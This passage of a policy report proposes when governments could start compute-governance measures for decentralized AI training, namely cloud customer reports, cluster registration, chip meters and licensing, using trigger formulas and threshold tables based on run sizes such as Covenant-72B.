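| Customer totals from cloud providers | 1 to 2 years | Yes | Moderate |
| Registration of clusters above 100 H100-equivalents | 1 to 2 years | Mostly | Moderate to high |
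| Compute meters in new chips | 5.5 to 8 years | Only partly | Moderate |
| Bandwidth caps | Unknown | Only partly | Extreme |

Governments should begin the first three now. Legislators could also pass the licensing law now, since it would have little effect until someone planned a training run large enough to meet its threshold.

Work on chip meters needs to start early because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, developing and distributing them could take about as long as chip manufacturing remains concentrated enough for governments to require them. A government can pay for prototypes now and decide later whether to make the meters compulsory, which gives it time to see whether decentralized training keeps growing.

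Collecting customer totals and registering clusters would affect many legitimate users immediately. Laws that allow these measures should state what has to happen before the measures begin.

### Setting a trigger early enough

If a measure takes *L* years to set up, a government has to start before runs reach the level it is worried about:

trigger = level / g^L

Suppose a government wants customer reports from cloud providers to be in place before a decentralized run reaches 10^25 FLOP, and the rule takes 18 months. If runs grow 20-fold a year, they become about 89 times larger in that period, so work has to start when the largest run reaches 1.1×10^23 FLOP. If they grow fivefold a year, work has to start at about 9×10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B is well above the lower figure and about half the higher one, so officials should already be drafting the rule unless they expect much slower growth.

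Legislators could pass the rule in advance and leave only the start date open. If providers then needed three months to begin reporting, the trigger would be about 5×10^24 FLOP at 20-fold growth.

Compute should not be the only trigger, because training methods are also improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A second trigger could be how many months a decentralized model lags behind the leading developers' models. Covenant-72B scored about as well on general knowledge as a model Meta had released 32 months earlier, which was not the best of its time. Clark similarly writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

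The levels below are suggestions, and governments should adjust them as evidence improves.

| Measure | Value in 2026 | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest public decentralized run | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 5×10^24 FLOP | Start customer reports |
| Lag behind leading developers | At least 32 months | 18 months | Lower the licensing threshold |
| Useful share of compute in a run with 30 or more workers and at least 70 billion parameters | No controlled test | 40% | Start registering clusters |
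| Confirmed unreported run above a legal threshold | Apparently none | One | Begin surprise inspections and require training logs |

### Runs that are not public

A trigger based on public runs can be late even when a developer isn't hiding anything. In March 2026, 0G Labs (2026) announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, eight months before the publicity about Covenant-72B. This is the company's own claim, and calculating the training compute would also require the number of tokens. But if officials learn about record runs eight months late while runs are growing 20-fold a year, the largest run could already be about seven times bigger than they think. Whoever keeps the public list should therefore ask organizers directly for parameter and token counts rather than rely on news reports.

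Private developers are a bigger problem than public networks. Public networks are limited by how many contributors they can attract, but the developer in Rahman's simulation needs only money, and could reach 10^25 FLOP with about $31 million in hardware. The largest public run is therefore a poor guide to what a wealthy private developer could do.

The third trigger in the table is more informative about private runs because it measures how well the methods work. Rahman assumes that about 37% of the compute would be useful in a run of this size. A public experiment that matched or exceeded that figure would make his cost estimates more credible and strengthen the case for registering small clusters. A private developer could still have better methods than any it had published.

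The last trigger works only if someone discovers the run, and by then the developer may have finished the model and copied it. Whistleblower rewards and detection research should therefore begin before any trigger is met.

Governments should also plan for the possibility that decentralized training stops growing. Cluster registration and compulsory training logs could expire after two years unless legislators voted to renew them. The latest values of all four measures would be published before the vote. If the largest public run had barely grown and no one had found an unreported run, universities and small companies would no longer have to comply.
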